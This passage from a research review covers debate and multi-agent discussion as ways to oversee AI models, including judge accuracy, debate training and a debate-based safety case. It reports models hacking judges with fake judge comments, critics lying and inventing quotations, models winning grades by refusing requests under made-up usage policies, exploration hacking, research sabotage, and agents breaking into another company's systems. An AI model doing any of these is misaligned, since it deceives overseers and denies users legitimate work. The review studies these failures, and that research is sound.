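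More capable judges did better on three of the four datasets, with little trend on the fourth. More capable debaters were no harder to judge, probably because a better model strengthens the arguments on both sides. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that more skilled debaters don't cancel the gains from a better judge. But more capable debaters did not help the judge either, whereas they did in Khan and colleagues' experiments with hidden texts.

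The researchers also estimated how well a weaker model could oversee one rated 400 points higher. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each model that passes its check goes on to oversee a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of two steps with a 70% chance each succeeds 49% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games (finding a hidden player, spotting sabotaged code and containing an AI in a simulated escape).

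Debate's lead here is mostly due to the scoring. A judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues note, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate is therefore less than 2 percentage points better than guessing. It is also an extrapolation, since the general ability scores of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

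### Choosing answers to please the judge

None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained against the judge. Full training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* approximated it with *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N solutions and the researchers keep the one the judge scores highest. As N grows, the chosen solution increasingly reflects how the judge scores, including its mistakes, but the model doesn't change.

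For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions. The questions were programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no", and the probability it assigned to "yes" was the solution's score.

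Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge scored highest raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy, a failure called judge hacking. On the grid puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge scored it, selection no longer lowered accuracy on the programming problems.

Using the critique that hurt the solution most, rather than an ordinary one, made no detectable difference to accuracy. However, the experiment had so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit from a stronger critic. A follow-up found that most of the benefit from extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over many of them, which resembles the effect of a larger jury.

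In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Elasky and colleagues found no effect of rebuttals. The critic's instructions may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, so the critic attacked correct solutions too, and a rebuttal let the proposer answer false accusations. A critic that is free to agree makes fewer false accusations. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

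One published example shows how little a judge may check. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two arms, each one step long, the proposed formula gives 6. When a critique also gave 6 and included no counterexample, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. When another critique gave 4 as the answer, the judge's score fell to zero.

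Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The first move always reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end takes three more moves on average. The formula was wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict with the help of a wrong calculation. The judge had to answer in one word, without writing out any working. When the researchers let it reason at length on the programming problems, it did better without a critic, but their other conclusions barely changed.

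### Arguing against a model's usual view

Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Experiments usually test this by assigning one debater a wrong answer, without checking which answer that debater would have given. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues began by measuring the views of four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it most often in five attempts and kept to it when they reworded the question. Of the 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, all four models gave stable answers to 145.

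All four models were more persuasive when they defended their usual view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder. However, when the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If the models mostly agree about moral dilemmas, the judge usually already favours the side a debater believes, so that side would tend to win even if the debater argued both positions equally well. These questions had no correct answers, so the study could not measure whether debate made the judge more accurate.

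In a separate comparison, however, GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's usual view and one against it, and tended to rate the argument against it as clearer and more relevant. A judge that rewards clarity and relevance could therefore favour the side opposed to the debater's usual view.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often in almost every matchup. People who judged the detective-story debates, however, chose the first speaker more often, so correcting for speaking order isn't safe without measuring its effect on each judge. The models also tended to choose the side that would appeal to the judge described to them, even when it conflicted with their usual view. This is a risk for any design that lets the proposer pick its own answer and rewards it for convincing the judge.

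### Deciding whether to add a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking two things before using debate to label answers: whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge will verify what it says. The other experiments suggest some further checks. A developer with a few hundred questions of the right kind, and known answers to them, could test a critic as follows:

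1. Show the judge only the strong model's answers. Record how often it accepts correct ones and how often it accepts wrong ones.
2. Ask the critic to classify the same answers. If it does no better than the judge, it is unlikely to be worth adding.
3. Give the judge each answer with the critic's opening statement, and compare the verdicts with those from the first step. If the comparison is with consultancy, a critic that only repairs the damage done by the proposer's defence will look useful.
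4. Replace some of the critic's statements with false ones. A judge who accepts these is no safeguard against a dishonest critic.
5. Try a better judge without a critic. In the stronger Qwen pairing this raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801, while a critic's opening statement raised the original judge to 0.846.

The test needs enough questions to detect the gain that matters. With 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for the Gemini pairing ran from 6 to 23 points, so a sample of that size would miss many worthwhile improvements.

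In the stronger Qwen pairing, plain accuracy was 7.6 points higher with debate than with consultancy. If the critic's opening statement accounts for all of that gain, it prevents about one wrong verdict for every 13 statements. The critic is then worth adding if preventing a wrong verdict justifies generating 13 statements and having the judge read them. For gpt-oss on code, the estimated gain was 1.3 points, so preventing one wrong verdict would take about 77 statements, if the gain is real. A developer who then trains the critic against the judge would need to repeat the test as training proceeds, because the critic may learn to win with false objections.

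## Training models by debate

The debaters in the experiments described so far did not learn from the judge's verdicts. In 2026, two groups reported training models by debate. In both cases, the models got better at mathematics without seeing any correct answers, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge.

### From votes to rewards

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model with this loop:

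1. A generator works on a mathematics problem in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and the votes can differ because its reasoning is partly random.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest.
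5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that texts with high rewards become more likely.

If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Apart from penalties for breaking the rules on format or length, the two rewards sum to one, so each side gains only what the other loses. One model plays both the generator and the critic, with different instructions for each, and learns from both roles. The judge is *frozen*, meaning that training never changes it.

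As in the 2018 proposal, developers keep only the first step after training. In a post about the work, the team compares the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the accused is guilty. The critic may even lie if that improves the generator's first answer.

### An early result with hidden texts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to make a judge clearly more accurate by training debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the QuALITY reading questions, hid the story from the judge and assigned each debater an answer. A small model, Llama 3 8B, debated a copy of itself. It wrote two speeches at each turn, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer.

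By the end of training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate, although the training did not reward accuracy. When the researchers trained a lone adviser to persuade the same judge, the judge became no more accurate. The debater had learned to quote roughly twice as many words from the story, while the adviser quoted less and repeated itself.

Debate seems to have outperformed a single adviser mostly because the judge heard both sides, with the debaters' replies to each other adding little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with two advisers who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% with a single adviser.

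Because the researchers assigned the answers, this experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers. The 2026 experiments let the generator choose its answer and measured how often that answer was right.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared debate with a single-player baseline, in which the judge saw the solution but no critique.

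They defined reward hacking as a fall in how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, measured with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and TN the wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

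Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. Later in training, 70 are still correct, but the judge now accepts 68 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. The generator's average reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.92, while the MCC has dropped to 0.29.

This is roughly what happened in the baseline. The judge's rewards kept rising, the MCC fell steadily, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. The generator had learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

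With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the directly rewarded model.

The 45% figure is rough because it rests on four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with true answers. If debate's real peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 73.7%, and the other two figures were exact, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The researchers also warn that their statistics treat several attempts at one problem as independent and so understate the uncertainty.

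Keeping accuracy at its peak matters more in practice than raising the peak by two points, because a developer with no answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall. The baseline's best version would therefore be hard to find. Debate reached its peak more slowly, partly because only half of the training went into writing solutions.

### Weaker judges and longer critiques

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The baseline did worst, a critique helped, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from the generator helped most. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found in experiments without training.

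The weak judge also led the debaters to behave worse. The critic invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the generator replied in capital letters. The extra turn made verdicts more accurate, but neither side was arguing as intended in the theory of debate.

Even with the normal judge, the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also excluded any objection that takes longer to explain.

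Telling the critic to be honest was not a substitute for the limit. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned no reward. It had learned to find skipped steps, but also to object to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a number should be real or complex. A critic that cooperates before training, like those in Elasky's experiments, may therefore stop once its reward depends on winning.

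In a separate test, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

Simpler remedies failed. The judge was easier to hack when it compared two solutions, and dividing solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, which suggests the critic must adapt as the generator does. Arcadia Alignment found no detectable benefit from a stronger critic, but its generator was not learning new tricks between rounds.

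### When the critic fools the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, used a similar loop and saw much more deception by the critic.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard competition problems | Harder part of MATH, an easier set |
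| Length of each critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, over 500 words |
| Last word | Critic, or generator if there was a rebuttal | Critic |
| Runs of each method | One to four | One |
| Judge's match with the truth | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Fell sharply after 50 steps in the longer debates |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose and held | Rose |

In Wells and colleagues' longer debates, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the generator could no longer respond. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the generator's accuracy kept rising. The generator ended up more accurate than the single-player baseline but less accurate than a model rewarded for correct answers.

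The training algorithm may explain why accuracy rose. It collects eight attempts at each problem and subtracts their average reward from each reward, so only the differences between attempts affect training. If half the attempts are right, and the critic's attacks leave the right ones with a reward of 0.3 and the wrong ones with 0.1, the average is 0.2. Right answers then score +0.1 and wrong ones −0.1, so the model still learns to solve problems despite the low rewards. If a judge gives every solution 0.95, all the differences are zero and the model learns no mathematics from the verdicts.

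A deceptive critic therefore harms the generator only to the extent that it makes right and wrong solutions look alike to the judge. If the critic wins every vote, all the rewards are zero and the generator has nothing to learn from. That may be why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

Kenton's team attributes the different results partly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in its set, and the team thinks this led Wells and colleagues to restrict the model's reasoning. The length of the critiques and the quality of the judge are better-supported explanations, because DeepMind varied both. When it removed the word limit or weakened the judge, its critic also began to win by bluster. A better judge is not enough by itself, because the same deception still appeared, though more slowly, when Wells and colleagues used the Qwen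 model as the judge.

Wells and colleagues caution that they ran each method once and spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline. They put the cost of a 100-step run at about $250, so repeating the experiment with DeepMind's word limits would be fairly cheap.

### What makes a judge easy to hack

Weakening the judge makes its verdicts worse and widens the gap between its ability and the generator's. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, tried to separate these effects by training small models on school word problems, without debate, in 12 pairings of generator and judge.

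In every pairing with the necessary records, the judge accepted more answers after training, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. One judge accepted 57% of a model's answers before training and 91% after, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Some of these small models may have been unable to improve much, since the smaller one made no clear gain even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers.

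Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end of it (a rank correlation of −0.69). The share of the smaller model's wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 16% to 47% for the largest Qwen judge and from 45% to 99% for the smallest. A judge's advantage over its generator was a weaker predictor. In a comparison that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the greater advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

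Twelve pairings are too few to determine which matters more. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the study provides little evidence about how well a weak judge can oversee a stronger model.

The errors that went undetected were often simple. One solution was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge accepted it, although a critic could have refuted it in one line.

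Models can still learn to exploit a judge that reasons before it scores, which might seem a simpler remedy than a critic. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used open-ended requests, which have no answer key, so a larger model graded the results. Models trained against reasoning judges earned very high grades by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

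As a next step, Kenton's team wants to try debate on tasks without checkable answers and suggests using a stronger AI judge to measure success. The results of Liu and colleagues are a problem for this plan because they show that a model can learn to fool the stronger judge too, without ever training against it.

### Why regret is a better target than loss

The theorems described earlier leave open how debaters would learn to win. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Tosca Lechner and colleagues study debaters who know only that their judge belongs to a set of possible judges and must learn from the verdicts which one they face. In each round, a proposer gives an answer and an argument, a responder replies, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer.

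Minimising *worst-case loss*, the number of rounds a debater would lose in the worst possible case, is a cautious goal, but it is useless for the responder. In the worst case, the proposer makes an irrefutable argument every time, so the responder loses every round whatever it says. A responder that always agrees therefore has the same worst-case loss as one that always objects.

*Regret* leaves out the rounds that the responder could not have won. Suppose that in 100 rounds the proposer makes 60 irrefutable arguments and the responder loses 75 rounds. The responder's regret is 75 − 60 = 15. The proposer lost the other 25 rounds. It could have avoided every loss had it known the judge, so its regret is 25. The number of wrong answers cannot exceed the sum of the two regrets, 40, because an irrefutable argument always supports a true answer and mistakes can therefore occur only in the other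 40 rounds.

An example modelled on one in the paper shows how much this matters. Every day the question is whether the same bridge is safe, and the correct answer is always "unsafe". The proposer answers "safe" or "unsafe" and cites either an inspection report or a photograph. If it cites the report, the judge says "unsafe" whatever the responder says. If it cites the photograph, the judge repeats the responder's opinion. The proposer has none of this information, so it picks one of the four combinations of answer and evidence at random, keeps that combination while it wins and tries another when it loses.

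The proposer starts with "safe" and the photograph a quarter of the time. If the responder always agrees, the judge does too, and the proposer gives the same wrong answer every day. Always agreeing is still an optimal strategy by worst-case loss. If the responder always objects, it has zero regret. Every combination except "unsafe" with the report then loses, and the proposer finds that one after an average of 1.5 losses.

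The example shows the danger of a critic that gives in too easily. It does not predict that training DeepMind's critic would fail, because that critic earned a reward for each vote it won and was not minimising worst-case loss. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, debates that allowed a draw did no better than the baseline.

Minimising regret does not guarantee good results either. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opposed debaters who minimise regret are wrong in half of all rounds, while two who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. They also show that if cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a learner can limit the mistakes caused by *k* wrong labels to about *k*, plus a term that grows more slowly.

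### A safety case that relies on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger the paper considers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example with false results.

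| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Training brings both debaters close to their best possible play | Partial, from mathematics, with no way yet to show that a model isn't holding back |
| 2. Debaters at that level are rarely wrong | Proofs for one protocol under certain conditions, but little support for the accuracy of human judges |
| 3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use | Indirect |
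| 4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | None from debate experiments |

To test the first premise, Kenton's team had earlier and later versions of its generator and critic play each other. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving. This shows that learning had levelled off, but the debaters could have settled on a mediocre strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that models trained in prover–estimator games, the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information.

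The first premise also requires that models do not engage in *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For instance, a critic might never use a certain good counterargument. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to rule this out. In the closest test, DeepMind told its generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy peaked near its usual level. Training could reinforce correct answers because the model still gave some, whereas a model that deliberately held back would not.

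The second premise compares a real debate with an imaginary one that follows every possible argument to the end and asks a judge about each. It requires that the real debate give nearly the same result, and that this result nearly always be true. The prover–estimator protocol was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote. Later proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues support the first requirement, including protection against obfuscated arguments, but only for stable arguments.

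The second requirement can be met only if judges make no serious systematic errors, and the experiments with detective stories suggest that people do make them. Even careful judges could fail to notice that an argument uses one word in two senses if each of them sees only a small part of the debate. Some truths may also have no step-by-step argument for a judge to check. For example, an experienced researcher may sense which project is promising without having such an argument.

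To satisfy the third premise, developers would keep training the system while it works, with every answer subject to debate. Accuracy held up over long training in DeepMind's experiment, which helps because the baseline would have got worse with the same training. But DeepMind tested its model on the kind of problem it was trained on, whereas a research agent would keep encountering new kinds.

The fourth premise depends partly on how often a model takes bad actions. Suppose writing a paper takes 1,000 actions and effective sabotage needs at least five bad ones. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. At 1% per action, it is about 97%. However, bad actions may not be independent, because a scheming model could coordinate them. Debate training has not come near such low error rates. DeepMind's best debate-trained models gave wrong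 final answers to a quarter of the problems, although failing a hard problem is not the same as acting harmfully.

The premise also assumes that the agent cannot get out of the data centre. That assumption has looked less safe since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lechner and colleagues cite the incident as a practical example of how hard it is to keep AI systems acting in people's interests.

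Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their safety case sketch, and they offer it mainly as a guide to research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify deploying a system that already exists, whereas engineers in other safety-critical industries use them to look for hazards throughout a system's life. By the engineers' standard, a developer would start looking for exploration hacking while the debaters were still in training.

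## Experiments with AI agents that revise each other's answers

Unlike the debates described so far, agent discussion has no judge to decide who is right. Each model can accept a better argument and revise its answer, and the group usually adopts the answer most models hold afterward. No outsider checks that answer, so the group has to correct its own mistakes.

### How a discussion works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. One of their examples is a school math problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems.

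1. Two copies of ChatGPT answer separately. One gets 595. The other sets up the wrong equation and gets 225.
2. The researchers show the copies both solutions and ask each for an updated answer. The mistaken copy now counts the rubies correctly but subtracts 35 from the emeralds, and gets 560. The other keeps 595.
3. The copies read each other's new solutions, and both answer 595.

In the main experiments, three copies of the model discussed each problem for two rounds. Their accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems was 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among three copies. On 100 school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85% with discussion, 77% for a single copy and 81% with voting, and the gap between discussion and voting was within the margin of error.

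Discussion can also produce an answer that no agent started with, which a vote cannot. In one case, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both miscalculated how long an interrupted download would take, and ChatGPT found the right answer after reading Bard's wrong one. But Du and colleagues also saw groups of agents settle on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it.

### What to compare it with

The vote in that experiment used three answers to each question, while the discussion used at least six. Extra answers often raise accuracy even if the models never read each other's work, so a fair comparison has to account for this difference.

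If three models answer a question and then revise their answers three times, they produce twelve answers. A researcher could compare their final result with the majority vote of twelve independent answers to test whether discussion is a good use of the computation. The researcher could also have each model revise its own answer three times without seeing the others, and compare the results to measure what reading other answers adds.

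### Voting against discussion

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with voting on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Five copies of a small model answered each question. The researchers took a majority vote either immediately or after the copies had discussed for two, three or five rounds.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the immediate vote averaged 76.9%, the best form of discussion 73.8% and a single copy of the model 72.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote averaged 72.4%, the best form of discussion 69.9% and a single copy 62.0%. The comparison favored discussion, because even the shortest discussions used 15 answers per question, while the vote used only five.

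For Qwen, though, the gap comes from arithmetic alone, where the vote scored 99% and the best discussion method scored 76%, lower than a single copy's score. Across the other six tasks, both methods scored about 73%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2 points when arithmetic was excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of a gain with a mathematical model that works like an urn. Suppose a copy's urn holds 6 balls marked with the correct answer and 4 marked with a wrong one. The copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. After each round it adds one ball for every answer given by the five copies, including its own. If all five started with the same urn, three of the five new balls will be correct on average, and the expected share of correct balls is

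(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%.

The share may rise or fall in a particular discussion, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

Copies of a model can give a more accurate group answer if they vote before discussion rather than after it. If five copies are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority answer is right 68% of the time. If discussion then makes them all agree without raising their average accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time.

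The proof treats every answer as one ball, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. A model that could recognise a sound argument would give correct answers more weight, and its accuracy would rise. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that these small models rarely gave correct answers more weight.

### Correct answers lost in discussion

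Average accuracy can stay flat even when agents change many answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared each group's majority answer before and after two rounds of discussion.

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On common-sense questions, it fell in all ten groups, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The average drop was also 3.4 points on a broad set of exam questions, although three groups improved. Accuracy on school mathematics changed little overall. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but the largest, a drop from 40% to 28% on the exam questions by a group of one Llama and two Mistrals, is outside it.

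Models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would earn a payoff only for being right. This did not significantly reduce how often the models abandoned correct answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

Switching answers after being outvoted can be sensible. If two equally capable models reach the same answer independently, their agreement is good evidence that it is correct. But a model that reads two matching answers cannot easily tell whether they are independent or repeat the same mistake.

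*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied debate between AI agents using logic puzzles. Each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). Teams of three models first assigned all the roles, then discussed the characters one at a time and voted. The share of puzzles solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

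These gains are much larger than in the other studies. But none of the controlled experiments had models go through the characters on their own, so much of the improvement could come from the extra reasoning about each character. A supervising model such as GPT-5 also broke ties, which may have raised the team scores a little.

In the study's results on majority pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer in 34.4% of the cases where it began a round sharing a wrong answer with most of its team. GPT-5 mini did so in 30.0% of such cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6% in one of its teams. Models that began in a correct majority were still right at least 97% of the time.

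Wu and colleagues conclude that majorities suppress independent correction. However, a weak model in a wrong majority has made the mistake itself and might not find the right answer alone either. Results from the stronger models show that a group can recover from a shared error. Such recoveries were rare, but they contributed more to a correct final solution than any other change of position the researchers tracked. Showing the models each other's confidence, changing the order of discussion or adding a second pass made little difference.

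### Wrong and unanimous

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, included the solitary control. They wrote or collected 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety, of which 1,700 have a reference answer. Three copies of the same small model answered each question, and the researchers compared three group decisions:

- **Vote:** the majority of the three first answers.
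- **Discussion:** the majority after three rounds in which each copy read the others' answers and revised its own.
- **Reflection:** the majority after three rounds in which each copy saw only its own previous answer.

The paper describes the vote as using the same amount of computation as the discussion, but the vote used three answers and the discussion used twelve. This leaves reflection as the only control that matches the discussion in computation.

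The researchers also measured *wrong unanimity*, the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer. The table shows their results after three rounds. The last two rows use the effective number of checkers, which is 3 if the copies' errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: discussion minus vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +1.2 points |
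| Wrong unanimity: discussion minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective checkers after reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective checkers after discussion | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Discussion raised Qwen's accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2% and Llama's from 77.3% to 77.8%. Only Llama clearly did better with discussion than with reflection, in which each agent revised its answer alone, and this was mainly because reflection had lowered Llama's accuracy. Agents also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after reflection (9.8% versus 6.6% for Qwen, and 19.2% versus 11.8% for Llama).

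After discussion, Qwen's group answer was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and on 9.8% of questions all three copies agreed on the same wrong answer. The copies were therefore unanimous in about 90% of the group's mistakes. For Llama the share was about 86%. A user who checked only the answers the copies disagreed on would have missed most of the errors.

An effective number of 1.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9 between the copies' errors. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are easy or hard for every copy, so Batra and colleagues separately analyzed the questions on which the first answers differed. After twelve rounds, three copies that had discussed those questions were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent checkers, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had revised alone.

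Discussion mostly spread an answer that two of the three copies already held. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, all three copies in Qwen and Llama groups ended with that wrong answer 76% of the time after discussion, compared with 54% and 43% after reflection.

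The researchers also tested when a copy changes its answer by forcing it to choose just after it had read the other answers, before it had written any reasoning. Among Qwen copies that changed their answer, this forced choice matched the new answer 65.4% of the time in discussion and 22.3% in reflection. Much of the reasoning that a copy writes after reading its peers' answers may therefore justify a choice it has already made. However, in Qwen, the peers' reasoning without the final answer moved the choice about twice as much as the final answer alone, so the copies were not just adopting their peers' conclusions.

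All three models also gave more weight to an answer if the prompt said its author had a strong track record. This claim had more effect than calling the author a professor. Anyone who could insert such a claim into a real discussion might sway it without a better argument.

The accuracy figures leave out questions with numerical answers, where Du and colleagues had found gains. They also leave out questions on which any copy gave an unreadable answer. Including those questions and counting unreadable answers as errors would have raised discussion's lead over the vote to about 3 points, but only because unreadable answers were most common in the first round. Choi and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per reply may also have affected the earlier comparison. At that limit, 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's replies broke off before the final answer. If this also happened in the arithmetic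 discussions with the older Qwen model, the limit caused part of voting's lead there.

All the models had roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems are thought to have. The logic puzzle results suggest that a stronger model may be better at rejecting a bad argument, but nobody has run the control in which a model works alone on leading models.

### How often models make the same mistake

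Copies of one model may already share most of their errors before any discussion. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4o-mini answered 74.8% of the common-sense questions correctly, and a vote among three copies reached 75.6%. Three copies with independent errors would have reached about 84%. On school mathematics, voting raised Llama from 76.4% to 87.6%, about as much as independence would predict. This seems to be because calculation slips vary from one attempt to the next, while misconceptions recur.

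Models from different companies might have different misconceptions. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies discuss 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds. The final majority was right 74.3% of the time. The models ended split two to one on 686 questions, and in 175 of those (25.5%) the outvoted model was right. Always choosing the better side of a split would therefore have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

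On the other 15.7% of questions, neither the majority nor a dissenting model had the right answer. If three equally accurate models erred independently and reached 74.3% accuracy by majority vote, all three would be wrong on only about 4% of questions, roughly a quarter of the actual rate. This comparison is rough because the models differed in accuracy and had already read each other's answers, so some of the shared errors may have spread during the discussion.

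### Mixing models

Using different models is the most obvious remedy, and a very small early test by Du and colleagues was promising. On 20 school mathematics problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two together 17. The test did not include a reported result for two copies of ChatGPT on the same problems.

Later results suggest that a weak partner can lower a group's accuracy more than its different perspective raises it. A group with one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral gained 5.6 points from discussing the exam questions but still finished at 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Replacing one of three GPT-4o-mini copies with Llama changed the final score by about a point or less on all three tasks.

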